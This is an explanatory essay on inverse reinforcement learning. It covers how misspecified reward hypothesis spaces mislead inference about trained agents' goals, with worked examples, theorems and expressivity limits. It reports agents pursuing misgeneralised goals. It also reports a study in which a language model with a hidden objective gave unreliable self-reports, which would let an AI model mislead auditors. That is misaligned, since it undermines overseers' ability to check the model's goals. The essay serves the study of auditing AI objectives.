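# When the reward hypothesis space excludes the goal a trained agent has learned

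## Inferring an agent's goal from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation) and a training algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL works backwards from the behaviour to the reward. The machine learning literature on IRL begins with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Economists had long been studying a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

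Nobody can search over every conceivable goal, so the investigator (the person or program inferring the goal) first has to choose a set of reward functions to consider as possible explanations. This set is the reward hypothesis space. It is unrelated to the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals can be expressed as reward maximisation. If the agent's real goal lies outside the set, the calculation still produces an answer.

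### Why a trained agent's goal needs inferring

We may need to infer an artificial agent's goal even when we know the reward function used to train it, because training only selects for behaviour that scores well in the training environments, and more than one goal can produce that behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and ran competently to the corner.

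Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) also requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new environment, which rules out incompetence. A few corrective examples during training do not always prevent it. In two of the three maze games built for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), agents trained with a standard method kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal.

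### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are), a set of actions (up, down, left, right), and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

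A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it names an action, or a probability for each action. Following a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the discounted return of that sequence is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible. One more quantity does most of the work in IRL. Q(s, a, R) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for reward R ever after. It satisfies a recursive equation, due to Richard Bellman:

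Q(s, a, R) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′, R),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Given a candidate reward and a model of the environment, a computer can solve this for Q, and so find out how good each action would look to an agent with that reward.

### The Bayesian version

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into one of updating probabilities. Their reason was that a typical record of behaviour holds too little information to single out one reward, so the honest output is a probability distribution over rewards. The investigator begins with a prior P(R) over the hypothesis space. Then comes a likelihood, the probability that an agent with reward R would take the action it actually took:

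P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, R)).

This is the Boltzmann model. The agent usually picks the better action, and picks it more reliably when the gap in Q is large. The number β sets how reliably: at β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it almost never errs. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every observed choice gives the posterior, up to a normalising constant:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

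In an invented numerical example, the mouse starts in the middle of a straight corridor, with the corner three steps to the left and the cheese three steps to the right. The hypothesis space contains two reward functions, one that gives 1 for reaching the cheese and one that gives 1 for reaching the corner. In each case, the episode ends when the mouse receives the reward. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 10.

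Under the cheese reward, a step to the right is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and a step to the left 0.9⁵ = 0.590, because the mouse must come back. The Boltzmann model turns that gap into odds of about 4 to 1, so a cheese-seeking mouse goes right 80% of the time. A corner-seeking mouse goes left 80% of the time. If the real mouse walks three steps left to the corner, the likelihood ratios for the three steps multiply to about 51. An investigator who started with even odds would then be 98% sure that the mouse wants the corner.

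Multiplying in this way assumes that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption, and also assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward and has stopped exploring. Their example of a suitable "expert" is an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning, and their experiments used simulated agents of this sort in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. The Bayesian method came much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. However, the true reward in each test assigned a number to every state, which is exactly the kind of reward the method searched over.

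### Four choices that fix the space

Hypothesis spaces used in practice usually contain infinitely many reward functions. Four choices determine which ones: the features, how they combine, whether reward can depend on history, and whether it depends on states or observations.

A feature is a function of the state, such as "the mouse is on the cheese" or "the distance to the nearest wall". Candidate rewards are built from features, so they cannot depend on a property of the world that no feature captures. In much of the literature, the investigator chooses the features by hand. For instance, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the feature map is known and only the weights are unknown.

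A reward function also needs a rule for combining features. The most common is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is a list of weights. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it for tasks like driving, where the designer knows which considerations matter but finds it hard to say how to trade them off. A weighted sum cannot express "cheese is good, but only in the dark" unless somebody adds a feature for cheese in the dark. Neural networks can learn such combinations without an added feature, and they can be used at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Google Maps users' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. But the reward a network computes can still depend only on the inputs someone has chosen for it.

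A reward space can also exclude goals that depend on history. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the set of all such functions, which is the widest possible Markov space. Ramachandran and Amir let reward depend on the state alone, to avoid overfitting. Neither space contains "reach the cheese after ringing the bell" unless the state records whether the bell has rung. Ramachandran and Amir also tried their method on adventure games, where the designer had already put this kind of memory into the state through items such as *hasKey*.

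The last decision is whether to define reward over the state of the world or over what the agent observes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that saw mazes as images. In one game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, and the image also showed the keys it had collected in a corner of the screen. After training with few keys and many chests, the agent was tested on levels with many keys and few chests. It went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, and occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys, which it already had. A reward for reaching key-shaped patches of the image explains these attempts, while a reward for picking up keys in the maze does not. An investigator who describes states only by the positions of objects in the maze excludes the reward that fits.

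The weighted sum gives a simple example of exclusion. Let φ have two entries, one for cheese and one for the corner. One of the games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also has a dish in the maze, and in training the cheese nearly always sits on it. Suppose an agent has learned to run to the dish. For every choice of w, a square with only the dish on it gets zero reward, the same as bare floor. So "reach the dish" is not in the space, and its prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability stays at zero however many steps are observed. A goal that is in the space but unlikely can still recover. If each step gives 4 to 1 evidence for it, as in the corridor, ten steps raise prior odds of one in a million to about even.

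Hypothesis spaces this narrow occur in practice. To check their definition of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues computed probabilities over objectives in a small gridworld, with one candidate reward function per accessible square, each giving 1 on its own square and 0 elsewhere. This served their purpose of distinguishing goal-directed runs from aimless ones. But the set included no reward function for reaching the goal marker wherever it is. A well-trained agent was still classified as goal-directed, presumably because the marker does not move within a run, so the reward function for some square always fits. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

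### Trained agents and human demonstrators

Most of these methods were developed for studying people, who are difficult subjects. Villin and colleagues study how to choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They assume that changing the environment is cheap and that demonstrations are expensive, since each one needs a skilled operator. The main advantage they claim for their method is that it needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. Rawat and Rust call running experiments on how subjects behave in different environments a "luxury". Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, add that a video of human behaviour is not divided into states and actions. They also expect the available data to be mostly short snapshots of many people, although a long record of one person would reveal more about long-term plans.

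An investigator can log a trained agent's every state and action, copy the agent, reset it to the same state a thousand times, and put it in environments designed to distinguish between two hypotheses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did this at a scale that would be impossible with human subjects. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then made dozens more agents by training copies of these on a second object. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, or 27,600 episodes per agent. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met as a goal. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a Boltzmann model with a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more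 often. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

An investigator can also examine a trained agent's internals. Langosco and colleagues did so with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always stood against the wall at the right-hand end of the training levels. With the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. That behaviour fits both "move right" and "go to the wall", so they built a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They also looked at the critic, a part of the agent that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. The critic's estimates therefore pointed to a different objective from the agent's actions, which shows that examining internals does not by itself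 establish what an agent's goal is.

A trained agent cannot reliably explain what it wants. A maze-running network cannot use language, and a language model's answers are poor evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about objectives and trained behaviour to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and to a version of it that the researchers knew had a hidden objective. It found the introspection of both unreliable and concluded that simple self-reports often have too high an error rate for real audits. The study tested only one base model, which is no longer recent, but an auditor would need positive evidence that a newer model does better before relying on its self-reports.

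Inferring goals from behaviour therefore remains attractive even for systems that can talk. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian IRL to language models, using preferences for one completion over another as evidence. It interprets a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit that evidence, but the width can only reflect disagreement among rewards in the hypothesis space.

### Three separate problems

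An inference of this kind can go wrong in three ways that are easily confused. First, the true objective may be missing from the hypothesis space, as the dish was. This is the subject here, and "misspecification" refers to it unless stated otherwise. Second, the behaviour may be ambiguous because several rewards inside the space explain it equally well, as the cheese and the corner do while the cheese is in the corner. Third, the investigator may have a wrong model of how objectives produce behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An IRL program that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that they like walks.

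Researchers use "misspecification" for more than one of these. Skalse and Abate use it to mean a wrong behavioural model. They ask how far a real agent can depart from the standard assumptions (perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model, and a variant that rewards randomness in the agent's choices) before the inferred reward is wrong. Their hypothesis space contains every function of state, action and next state, so it includes every Markov reward.

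## What inference returns when the true objective is missing

A reward outside the hypothesis space keeps a probability of zero, as "reach the dish" did. But the posterior must still add up to one, so all of the probability goes to rewards inside the space. As the data grow, one of these rewards usually ends up with nearly all of the probability, even if none of them is right.

### Certain about the wrong feature

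In another invented example, an agent always goes to the cross. Each maze holds a cross and one other object, and exactly one of the two is red. An investigator watches the agent in 100 mazes, and the cross is red in 70 of them. The investigator records only the colour of the object the agent picks, and considers only two hypotheses. Either the agent likes red and picks the red object 60% of the time, or it dislikes red and picks the red object 40% of the time.

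In the record, the agent chose the red object 70 times and the other object 30 times. Each red choice multiplies the odds that the agent likes red by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each of the other choices divides them by 1.5. Together, the 100 choices multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, about 11 million. An investigator who began with even odds is now almost certain that the agent likes red, although the agent ignores colour.

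The log-likelihood of the winning hypothesis measures how well it predicts the agent's actual choices. It is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the hypothesis assigned to those choices, so it is zero for perfect predictions and negative otherwise. The unit is the nat, and a one-nat lead over another hypothesis multiplies the odds in favor of the leading one by about 2.7.

| Hypothesis | Log-likelihood of the 100 choices |
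|---|---|
| Picks red 40% of the time | −79.5 |
| Picks at random | −69.3 |
| Picks red 60% of the time | −63.2 |
| Picks red 70% of the time (the best colour-only model) | −61.1 |
| Always picks the cross | 0 |

The 60% hypothesis leads the 40% hypothesis by 16.2 nats, the same factor of 11 million as before. If the investigator tries every strength of preference for red, the fit improves by only another 2.2 nats. This small gain does not mean the model is nearly right, because a hypothesis about shape would improve the fit by 63 nats. A good fit within a vocabulary (here, colour) is therefore little evidence that the vocabulary is right.

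### Why more data does not help

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. Let p be the probability that the agent makes a given choice, and q the probability that the hypothesis assigns to that choice. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the agent's actual choices, and it is zero only if the predictions match the behaviour exactly. In the mazes p is always 1, because the agent always goes to the cross. The divergence is 0.632 nats per maze for the 60% hypothesis and 0.795 for the 40% hypothesis.

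When the investigator compares two hypotheses, p cancels out. The log odds grow by the difference between the two divergences, 0.162 nats per maze, so they reach 16.2 nats after 100 mazes and would reach about 162 after 1,000. The investigator would become certain of the better hypothesis just as quickly if both were much further from the truth, as long as that difference stayed the same.

This behaviour is quite general. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a limited set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the data's true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates around the allowed hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth,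 and derived the rate. Their theorems assume that the observations are independent and come from one distribution. Choices in separate, randomly drawn mazes satisfy this assumption, but successive steps through the same maze do not. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, took a preliminary step towards relaxing it by studying observations that are independent but come from different distributions.

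The theorems also require at least one allowed hypothesis to have finite divergence from the truth. An investigator who assumes a perfectly optimal agent can violate this condition, since a single mistake by the agent may rule out every reward in the space. Under the Boltzmann model, every action has positive probability, so no observation can rule out a reward, and inference always returns one.

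Two wrong hypotheses may also be equally close to the truth. Berk gave an example in which the posterior then never converges. This happens in the mazes too if the cross is red at random half the time. Each maze moves the log odds up or down by 0.405 nats, so they follow a random walk. After 10,000 mazes, there is about a 91% chance that the investigator is more than 99% sure of one of the two hypotheses, with each equally likely to be the favored one. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is right.

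The posterior's width can also be misleading. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that in smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the closest point, but the curve's width can misrepresent the uncertainty in the estimate. In their example, a statistician estimates a mean and wrongly assumes that the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is actually 10, an interval that should contain the mean 95% of the time contains it only about 16% of the time. If it is much smaller than 1, the interval is far too wide. So we cannot rely on the posterior's width to measure uncertainty, even about which wrong hypothesis is closest.

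Being wrong about one part of a model is sometimes harmless. In the 2006 paper, Kleijn and van der Vaart also considered a statistician who fits a curve and wrongly assumes that the errors around it are normally distributed. Under their conditions, the posterior still converges to the right curve, because the closest hypothesis has the right curve and is wrong only about the errors. The investigator's mistake in the mazes does matter, because the agent's goal depends on the missing feature.

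### No hypothesis fits, or a wrong one does

A missing objective can cause two kinds of failure. In one, no hypothesis in the space fits the behaviour, and an investigator who looks at the right data can discover this. Suppose the investigator of the cross-seeking agent sorts the 100 mazes by the shape of the red object. The agent went to the red object in all 70 mazes where it was a cross and in none of the other 30. Under the 60% hypothesis, the first result alone has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. The comparison rules out both colour hypotheses and any other fixed preference for red.

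But the investigator can make this comparison only if somebody recorded the shapes. With colours alone, the investigator sees 70 red choices in 100, and an agent that picked red 60% of the time would produce at least that many in about one of every 40 sets of 100 choices. That is weak evidence of a problem, and adding a 70% hypothesis would remove that evidence. Whether a test detects a missing hypothesis therefore depends on what it compares, which a later section covers.

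In the other failure, a wrong hypothesis fits wherever the investigator has watched the agent but fails elsewhere. Suppose the cross is red in all 100 mazes. "Always goes to red" then predicts every choice, so sorting the choices by shape reveals no errors. More mazes of the same kind would not help. The investigator has to build a maze with a cross that is not red. Langosco and colleagues did the equivalent when they moved the coin away from the end of the level.

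A milder version of this problem already affects the confident answer in the original example. If the investigator watches the agent in 100 more mazes, and the cross is red in only 30 of them, the record will contain 100 red choices and 100 others. The odds will then fall from 11 million to one back to exactly even, even though the agent has not changed. The closest hypothesis depends on the mazes as well as on the agent, so a posterior from one set of environments may be worthless in another.

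Widening the reward hypothesis space tends to hide a misfit that would otherwise be visible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and its successors mostly use Markov rewards, and a sufficiently flexible Markov reward can fit almost any behavior in a single environment, including any stationary deterministic policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward under the maximum-entropy model, in which the agent also gains from acting randomly. If the agent does not choose as this model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the agent's own.

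Villin and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for a special case. If the expert's behaviour exactly matches a reward in the space that is close to the true one, then with enough data the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert does. This covers an expert who acts more randomly, or less randomly, than the investigator assumed, since that is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a constant. The result does not apply to an agent that always goes to the cross, because no colour reward explains that behaviour. It also excludes experts that never act randomly, and many trained agents may be close to that.

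### When the link from reward to behaviour is wrong

Most theoretical work on misspecified IRL assumes that the hypothesis space contains the true reward and studies errors in the behavioural model instead. Research on imitation makes a similar assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), for example, allows an expert whose policy the learner cannot reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward is in the learner's reward class.

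Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an investigator can get wrong about an agent: which actions it can take, what it knows, and how far ahead it plans. If the investigator wrongly believes that an agent could take some action, the agent will seem to place a high value on avoiding it.

Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. They ran Bayesian IRL on her choices with a model in which she is optimal apart from random noise. An optimal agent that cared about the task would do it on the first day, because waiting carries a small cost. After six days of procrastination, the model gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finally did it, the best explanation under the model was that her choices had been very noisy all along, and the estimate of the task's value returned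 to roughly where it had started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, and never gave a high probability that she did not care. Both models could represent the value Alice placed on the task, but the first was wrong about how that value affected her behaviour, and its noise parameter hid the error.

Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A program that includes the goal in its model could predict all of them, but a small mistake about how the person plans might bring its accuracy below 99%. Inference would then select the wrong reward even though the right one was in the space. One objection is that a detailed model of how people work would reveal their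 goals. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but reply that models with a better account of the underlying mechanism do not always predict better. In language modelling, simple models of word sequences did better than models based on grammatical trees.

In Skalse and Abate's framework, the agent turns its true reward into a policy by one rule, and the investigator finds a reward that would produce the same policy under a different rule. Their 2023 paper counts the inference as successful if the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, give the same ranking of all policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the size of the error as a distance between the two rewards, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings.

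| What the investigator gets wrong | Model the investigator uses | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rule for choosing actions | Perfect optimality | No error of any kind is safe |
| The agent's rule for choosing actions | Boltzmann | Optimal policies are right if the agent tries every action and favours the best ones |
| How reliably the agent picks better actions (β) | Boltzmann | Policy ordering is right |
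| How much the agent gains from randomness | Maximum entropy | Policy ordering is right |
| The discount factor γ, by any amount | All three | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 |
| The transition function T, by any amount | All three | No guarantee of an error below 0.5 |
| The observed policy, by any amount | Boltzmann or maximum entropy | No guarantee of an error below 1 |

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor γ would give a nearly correct reward, but a year later they proved that this is not always true. The reason is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole path, these terms cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the agent's behaviour does not change.

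Suppose the investigator assumes γ = 0.99 while the agent uses 0.98. The investigator cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped version, because at 0.99 both lead to the same behaviour. At 0.98 the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each step leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 on one square, the agent in effect gets an extra 10 each time it arrives there. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, bringing the two discounts closer together does not limit the error. The argument for the transition function is similar, using changes to the reward that average out under one set of probabilities but not under another.

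*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether these cases are rare exceptions. For the discount and the transition function they are not, because for every true reward there is a badly wrong one that the investigator cannot distinguish from it. The result on the observed policy is less worrying because its proof uses rewards very close to zero, for which an agent behaves almost randomly whether the reward is positive or negative. Skalse and Abate expect such rewards to be unlikely in practice.

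Someone who trained the agent has an advantage over an investigator who studies people, because the simulator's transition function and the discount used in training are both known. However, the agent may not have learned to plan with that discount.

All of these theorems assume that the true reward is in the space. Skalse and Abate consider restricted spaces, but they restrict the true reward and the inferred reward together. They also require that the investigator's model can explain every policy the agent might produce, which the colour-only model cannot do. So the theorems do not bound the error when the true reward is outside the space.

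Narrowing the reward space can protect against a wrong discount by excluding rewards that would be misleading when paired with it. For example, if every allowed reward pays out for only one particular transition, the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a space that small will probably leave out the agent's goal, and Skalse and Abate warn that anyone who restricts the space must make sure it still contains the true reward.

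Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about the behavioural model. They show that in any environment with continuous actions, an adversary can cause a huge error in the inferred reward by changing the agent's behaviour very slightly, and only at the observed actions. But they also prove that under an additional assumption (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour. Roughly, the assumption is that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. This assumption fails in a simple navigation problem they construct. However, in their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar landing game, some of which used data from real people, small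 errors in the behavioural model did not cause large errors in the reward.

This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of reward parameters best explains the data. That assumption rules out the shaped versions of the reward that cause the discount problem. They also assume that the true parameters are among those the investigator considers.

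## Objectives that no Markov reward can express

Even the widest space of Markov rewards excludes goals that depend on unrecorded history, like the one about the bell and the cheese, and some objectives that don't involve the past at all. Researchers have mostly studied these limits for designers who want to know whether a reward can express their intended task. An investigator can use the same results by substituting the agent's objective for the designer's task.

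### What it means to capture a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward. In the simplest case, her task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses this task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy does worse. A looser version allows acceptable policies to differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

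Alice may also care about differences among bad policies, since walking into a fire is worse than standing still. She can then rank the policies, and a reward captures her ranking if the policies' expected returns follow the same order. Or she can rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, to express a preference about how Bob reaches a goal and how long he takes.

Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task has instances that no Markov reward captures. They assume a finite environment with a fixed start state and consider only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. In one example, which has little practical interest, Alice prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches. Both policies therefore earn the same reward under any reward function.

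### Choosing different actions in two states

Their more interesting example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, 1 and 2. The task is to choose a different action in each state. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in s₀ and action 2 in s₁. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the unacceptable ones are π₁₁ and π₂₂. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or" (XOR).

Suppose the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next. Every policy then makes the same expected discounted number of visits to each state, d₀ to s₀ and d₁ to s₁. Let r₀(1) be the expected reward for taking action 1 in s₀, and so on. The values of the four policies are

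V₁₂ = d₀r₀(1) + d₁r₁(2)

V₂₁ = d₀r₀(2) + d₁r₁(1)

V₁₁ = d₀r₀(1) + d₁r₁(1)

V₂₂ = d₀r₀(2) + d₁r₁(2).

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal, with value M, then V₁₁ and V₂₂ add up to 2M. Neither can be greater than M, so both equal M, and all four policies are optimal. The equation also rules out the looser version of the task, because two numbers cannot both be larger than two others that have the same sum.

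Abel and colleagues add that no other choice of transition function or discount factor makes this task expressible. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general reason in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. So any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is optimal too.

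The same rule excludes the goal "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. A reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" optimal also makes it optimal to go left in some squares and up in others.

### Deciding whether a reward exists

For a given task and finite environment, a computer can determine whether any Markov reward captures the task. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's expected return is the sum of d(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. The environment and the policy determine d, so only the rewards are unknown. Requiring one policy's return to exceed another's by at least ε therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with ε above zero, or establish that none exist.

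Comparing every pair of policies would be slow, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions, there are 81 policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for 20. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues avoid most of this work by comparing the acceptable policies only with their neighbours. A neighbour is an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. These comparisons are enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever doing worse. Such a path from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one has to pass through a neighbour.

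The efficient algorithm works only if rewards can take any value. If each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function produces a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike, but Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may depend on the environment.

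The mixing rule accounts for much of this. If every policy visits every state, two policies that differ in more than one state can't both be optimal unless other policies are optimal too. In an environment of this size, each policy has 80 alternatives, and only eight differ from it in just one state, so about nine in ten random pairs are inexpressible. But a random set of policies is not much like a goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often a trained agent's objective would be inexpressible.

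### Several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate study kinds of objectives that people might actually want. They require a reward to order all policies as the objective does, including policies that choose actions at random, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy.

They first prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ordering of policies under an objective that combines several rewards only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between eating and drinking, and gets one unit of food or water each time. With γ = 0.9, always eating gives an expected return of 10 for food and 0 for water, and always drinking gives the opposite. Tossing a coin at every step gives 5 of each. A max-min objective scores a policy by the lower of its two returns, so coin-tossing scores 5 and the other two policies score 0. Under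 any weighted sum, coin-tossing scores the average of the other two, so it cannot beat both.

A Markov reward also cannot express lexicographic objectives, which rank policies by one reward, such as safety, and use a second, such as speed, only to break ties. If speed has any weight in the combined reward, a large enough gain in speed could outweigh a tiny loss of safety, but with no weight it cannot break ties. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

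Markov rewards fail to express lexicographic objectives because policies that choose at random can make the loss of safety as small as we like. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero loss of safety among them, and a reward with a large enough weight on safety reproduces the lexicographic ordering. An investigator who found this reward would have a nearly correct picture of the agent. But the weight that works in one environment may be too small in another.

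Markov rewards are also limited in expressing aversion to risk. Someone may prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have the same effect as applying such a function to another Markov reward's return. This is because two Markov rewards that rank all infinite trajectories in the same way must have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

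Their theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including sequences that are impossible in a particular environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can express risk aversion. Each state there determines the agent's whole history, so the reward can depend on how much the agent has already collected.

### The axioms behind a Markov reward

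Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, though it may be indifferent between them.
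- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility function over whole histories. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step causes, but this change may depend on everything that came before. A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, roughly that adding the same first step to two possible futures can weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to express the preferences, if the discount factor may vary from step to step.

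The XOR task violates the fifth axiom because in s₁ the agent prefers action 2 if it took action 1 in s₀, and action 1 if it took action 2. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a similar condition called memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks possible futures.

Other inexpressible objectives violate the standard axioms. The max-min agent rates always eating and always drinking at 0, so independence would require it to rate a coin toss between the two at 0, but it rates the coin toss at 5. Lexicographic objectives violate continuity, because no chance of extra speed makes up for a loss of safety. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing a goal as a reward assumes that the goal's parts can be compared and traded off against one another.

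### A Markov reward for any deterministic policy

Even when these theorems show that no Markov reward can express an agent's objective, a Markov reward can often explain the agent's behavior. For any policy that assigns one action to each state, we can define a reward of 1 for taking the assigned action and 0 for taking any other. The policy then earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn. A policy that takes a different action in a state it visits earns less.

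Skalse and Abate give an equivalent construction in an appendix. It shows that every task is expressible if a task is just one deterministic policy, which is why they study orderings of policies instead. The construction gives the named action a Q-value exactly 1 higher than any other action's, so a Boltzmann model with β = 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely as each alternative. An investigator whose hypothesis space includes this reward will see an almost perfect fit.

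But the fit can be misleading. Suppose an agent with the XOR objective follows π₁₂ and spends half its time in each state. With γ = 0.9, the construction gives the following values.

| Policy | Under the agent's objective | Value under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₂ (observed) | Acceptable | 10 |
| π₂₁ | Acceptable | 0 |
| π₁₁ | Unacceptable | 5 |
| π₂₂ | Unacceptable | 5 |

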